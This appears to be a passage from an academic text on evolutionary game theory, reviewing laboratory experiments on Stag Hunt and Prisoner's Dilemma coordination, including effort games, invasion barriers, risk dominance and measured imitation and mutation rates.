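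In the two-person Stag Hunt, rewarding every stag hunter by u or fining every hare hunter u changes the difference between the strategies' payoffs by the same amount. Under pairwise comparison, either affects selection in the same way as reducing the value of a hare from h to h − u. With h = 3, any u above 0.5 makes Stag risk-dominant. In Ogbo and colleagues' game, firms can also refuse to sign. Rewards for keeping promises give them a reason to sign, but fines for breaking promises do not. The institution's costs also differ, even in the Stag Hunt, because once everyone hunts stag it must keep paying rewards but has nobody to fine.

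## Laboratory tests with people, 1990 to the present

In a coordination experiment, a small group of people usually plays the same game for money for 5 to 75 rounds. That is long enough to see which equilibrium the group approaches from its first choices and how people respond to payoffs. It is usually too short for a group that has settled at one equilibrium to move to the other, and theories of long-run selection are about such moves. The experiments therefore mostly test basins of attraction and those theories' assumptions about imitation and mutation.

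### Effort in large groups and in pairs

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a Stag Hunt with seven levels of effort in place of two strategies. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without communicating, and then learned the lowest effort in the group. Each earned, in dollars,

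0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Everyone earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns $0.10. In some sessions the same students later played in pairs, or with effort made free. The results were as follows:

| Whose efforts counted | Cost of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 to 16 players | $0.10 per unit | 72% at the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
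| All 14 to 16 players | None | 96% at the highest effort by round 5 |
| All 14 to 16 players, cost restored | $0.10 per unit | 84% at the lowest effort within 5 rounds |
| Pairs, new partner each round | $0.10 per unit | No clear trend |
| Pairs, same partner throughout | $0.10 per unit | 90% at the highest effort within 7 rounds |

If players could choose only 1 or 7, the game would be a Stag Hunt in which the hunt succeeds only if the whole group takes part. In a pair, 7 is the better choice if the partner chooses it with a probability above one half. In a group of 15, the probability that all 14 others choose 7 must be above one half, so if they choose independently, each must choose it with a probability above 95 per cent.

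The large groups and the changing pairs differed only in group size, G. The population size, N, was the same because the pairs were drawn from the same 14 to 16 students, so the experiment did not test how N affects coordination. In most of the two-player models, a larger N helps Stag by weakening spite, whereas in this experiment a larger G made coordination collapse.

Crawford applied Schaffer's finite-population ESS to both cases. When the whole population plays together, spite makes every effort level except the lowest unstable, but in changing pairs every level is stable if there are at least four players. These predictions fit the results, but the results can also be explained without assuming that the students compared their earnings with each other's. First-round efforts varied widely, so a large group was likely to contain someone who chose a low effort, and the best reply to a low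 minimum is to match it. Crawford also points out that full effort would become an ESS if a few players could shirk without reducing output, though few analysts would expect this to change people's behaviour much.

The fixed pairs are further from the models, because a player who meets the same partner every round can choose a high effort to encourage the partner to do the same. The players in evolutionary game theory are anonymous and cannot do this.

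In a companion experiment published in 1991, players in groups of nine earned more when their effort was close to the group's median and when that median was high. With three minor exceptions, the groups converged within 5 or 10 rounds on the equilibrium set by their initial median, much as the replicator equation would suggest.

### The same barrier with different incentives

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, varied the incentive to choose the better reply. Their three games all have an invasion barrier of 80 per cent, but being on the wrong side of it costs more in some than in others. For each game, eight groups of eight people played 75 rounds with random partners. The shares of Stag below come from Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*,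 who reanalysed the data:

| Payoffs a, b, c, d | Stag's advantage at share x | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 0, 35, 40 | 50(x − 0.8) | 53% | 31% |
| 45, 0, 40, 20 | 25(x − 0.8) | 70% | 55% |
| 45, 0, 42, 12 | 15(x − 0.8) | 75% | 71% |

(The last row includes a later experiment with an equivalent game. In the first game c is below d, so it is a Stag Hunt only in a looser sense.)

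In all three games, the share of players choosing Stag started below the barrier. It fell fastest where the incentive was largest, as it would under stronger selection. In a large population under pairwise comparison, moving from the second game to the first has exactly the same effect as doubling the selection strength β.

But the analogy is limited, because β can't explain why choices already differed in the first round, before anyone had learned anything. Battalio and colleagues also changed more than the size of the advantage. In the first game, Hare pays 35 or 40, so it is nearly riskless, and all-Stag pays only 5 more than all-Hare. In the third, Hare pays 12 or 42, and all-Stag pays 33 more than all-Hare.

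A follow-up by Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, separated the two changes. It again used three games with a barrier of 80 per cent, 64 people per game and 75 rounds. The frequency of Stag did not change when the incentive rose and the relative spread of the two strategies' payoffs stayed the same, but the frequency of Hare rose sharply when only the relative spread changed. A larger incentive did make players more likely to choose the better reply and more sensitive to past play. The incentive therefore resembles β in that it affects how strongly people respond to their situation, but it does not by itself explain how many of them choose Stag.

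Copying higher earners would also have given a different result in groups this small. If one of eight stag hunters switches to hare in the third game, he earns 42, while the others average 38.6 over all possible partners. Players who copied higher earners would follow him, so all-Stag would be unstable. In the first game, he would earn only 35, less than the others. Spite should therefore make all-Stag hardest to maintain in the third game, but people hunted stag most in that game.

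Groups playing the same game could reach very different results. In the second game, the number hunting stag in round 8 ranged from one of the eight players in some sessions to seven in others. This fits a theory with two basins of attraction, or at least a theory in which early luck matters, but it does not show which equilibrium prevails in the long run. Once all eight hunt hare, at least six must switch at the same time before Stag is the better reply for the rest. If each player switches by mistake 10 per cent of the time, this happens about once in 43,000 rounds. Even at 25 per cent, it happens only about once in 240 rounds, which is more than three times the length of the session.

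### Predicting Stag from the payoffs

Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight earlier experiments, including the two just described, with 970 people in 90 sessions. Players could not communicate beforehand and changed partners between rounds. Payoff dominance alone predicted behaviour badly. In two of the games, nobody hunted stag by round 8.

Risk dominance predicted choices better. In the two games where Stag was risk-dominant, 96 and 100 per cent of players chose it in round 8. But where Hare was risk-dominant, the share choosing Stag ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Even among games with a barrier of 80 per cent, it ranged from 13 to 71 per cent. This seems to be partly because some experiments matched the same two people more often, and Stag was more common in those.

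Few of the earlier games had a low barrier, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a wider range. Seventy students played 16 games at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. All 16 games had a = 90 and d = 60, while b and c varied. (In half of them c is below d.) Eight of the games show the pattern:

| Payoffs b and c | Invasion barrier | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
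|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 25 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 30, 45 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 10, 25 | 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 40, 65 | 44% | 73% | 84% |
| 20, 45 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 20, 65 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 40, 85 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 10, 85 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

People generally hunted stag more often when the barrier was lower, and this relationship grew stronger with experience. But risk dominance did not guarantee that most people would hunt stag. In round 15, fewer people hunted stag with a barrier of 47 per cent than with a barrier of 80 per cent. With a barrier of 43 per cent, the share hunting stag rose above 90 per cent in one session and fell below 20 per cent in another.

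In a rough test on the same data, the replicator equation predicts the direction of change fairly well from Stag's starting share and the barrier. When results are averaged over the four sessions, 13 of the 16 games moved in the predicted direction between the first round and the last. In the other three, Stag started above the barrier but its share still fell, which shows some bias towards Hare, though in one of these games Stag started only about one percentage point above the barrier.

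Playing several games at once may have contributed to that bias. Another 134 students played just one game each, with a barrier of either 40 or 62 per cent, and Stag was more common in both than when the same game was one of 16. At 62 per cent, where Hare is risk-dominant, Stag became more common with experience and reached high levels. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that the 16 games were harder to think about, so they gave 142 students versions with five possible actions. These students behaved much like those in the single two-action games, which is evidence against at least this kind of complexity as the cause. In the first round of the 16-game sessions, Stag was more common in a game if the games next to it on the screen had low barriers, which no evolutionary model in which payoffs alone drive behaviour would predict.

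Risk aversion does not seem to explain the failures of risk dominance. Another 70 students earned points that each added one percentage point to their chance of winning a fixed $35, which should make players care only about expected points. By round 15, these students behaved no differently from the others in any of the 16 games.

People may treat losses differently from small gains. In one-shot Stag Hunts from 2025, *Loss avoidance during social interactions* found that 77 per cent of players chose Stag when a wish to avoid losses should favour Hare, and 99 per cent when it should favour Stag. Pairwise comparison, by contrast, depends only on the difference between two payoffs, whether they are gains or losses. Players cannot learn from earlier rounds in a one-shot game, so these rates describe only where a population might start.

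### How people copy and experiment

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, measured imitation and random changes of strategy directly. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the estimates may not apply exactly to the Stag Hunt. In 25 groups of 16, 400 students played 25 rounds on a four-by-four grid whose edges joined up, so that everyone had four neighbours. The neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed every round in the other ten. For each neighbour, a player earned €0.30 for mutual cooperation, €0.10 for mutual defection, €0.40 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing for cooperating against a defector. After each round, players saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned.

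To estimate the strength of selection, Traulsen and colleagues compared each player with the most successful neighbour who had used the other strategy. They fitted the copying formula from pairwise comparison and, with payoffs in euros, found β = 1.2, with an error of 0.25. At this value, a player would switch 65 per cent of the time if the neighbour earned €0.50 more, and 35 per cent if the neighbour earned €0.50 less.

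Whether this counts as weak selection depends on population size. The largest possible gap between two players' earnings was €1.60, compared with 5 in the running example. If people respond equally to the largest gap in each, β in the running example would be about 0.4. With 16 hunters and h = 1, a lone stag hunter would then be about 11 per cent more likely than a neutral mutant to take over, as the one-third law predicts. With 100 hunters, his chance would be less than a tenth of a neutral mutant's, contrary to the law. Traulsen and colleagues also concluded that results for weak selection may not always apply.

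Defectors were less willing than cooperators to switch strategies at the same difference in payoff. The threshold of one half in models of pairwise comparison depends on a copying rule that treats both strategies alike. If hare hunters were similarly reluctant to switch, the threshold would be below one half, which would make it harder for selection to favour Stag.

The estimates are much further from the assumption of rare mutation. Players whose four neighbours had all made the same choice as them could not copy a different one, yet cooperators in this position switched 28 per cent of the time and defectors 25 per cent. The rare-mutation formula for long-run shares holds only if the mutation rate is far below 1/N², which is 0.4 per cent for 16 players.

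A player who chooses at random between Stag and Hare switches strategy half the time, so a switching rate of 25 per cent is equivalent to choosing at random in half of all decisions. In the earlier example with ten hunters, that rate of random choice left Stag only slightly ahead of Hare.

Some of these switches may not be random, because a cooperator among cooperators can earn more by defecting. The 28 per cent figure also rests on only 45 cases, compared with 1,400 for the defectors. In a Stag Hunt, a player who leaves a unanimous group lowers his own payoff, so there may be fewer such switches. Experimentation also declined over time. At first, 38 per cent of choices differed from what a player would have chosen by copying the best-paid player in view, and the fitted curve falls to about 15 per cent by round 25. The mutation rate therefore was not constant within a session, and behaviour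 was still changing when the session ended.

When players often choose at random, having fixed neighbours no longer seems to help cooperation. About 70 per cent of players cooperated at the start, whether their neighbours were fixed or changing. Cooperation then declined in both treatments, with no lasting difference between them, and stable clusters of cooperators never formed. Traulsen and colleagues also simulated players who copied their best neighbour but often chose at random, and fixed and changing neighbours again gave almost the same result.

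*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* compared people playing a Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid with simulated players on a 13-by-13 grid who always copied the neighbour with the highest payoff. The simulated populations ended with either no cooperation or a very high level of it, depending on their starting conditions, and never matched the level people reached. More than 70 per cent of people's choices were consistent with the copying rule, but with only two actions available, many would fit it by chance.
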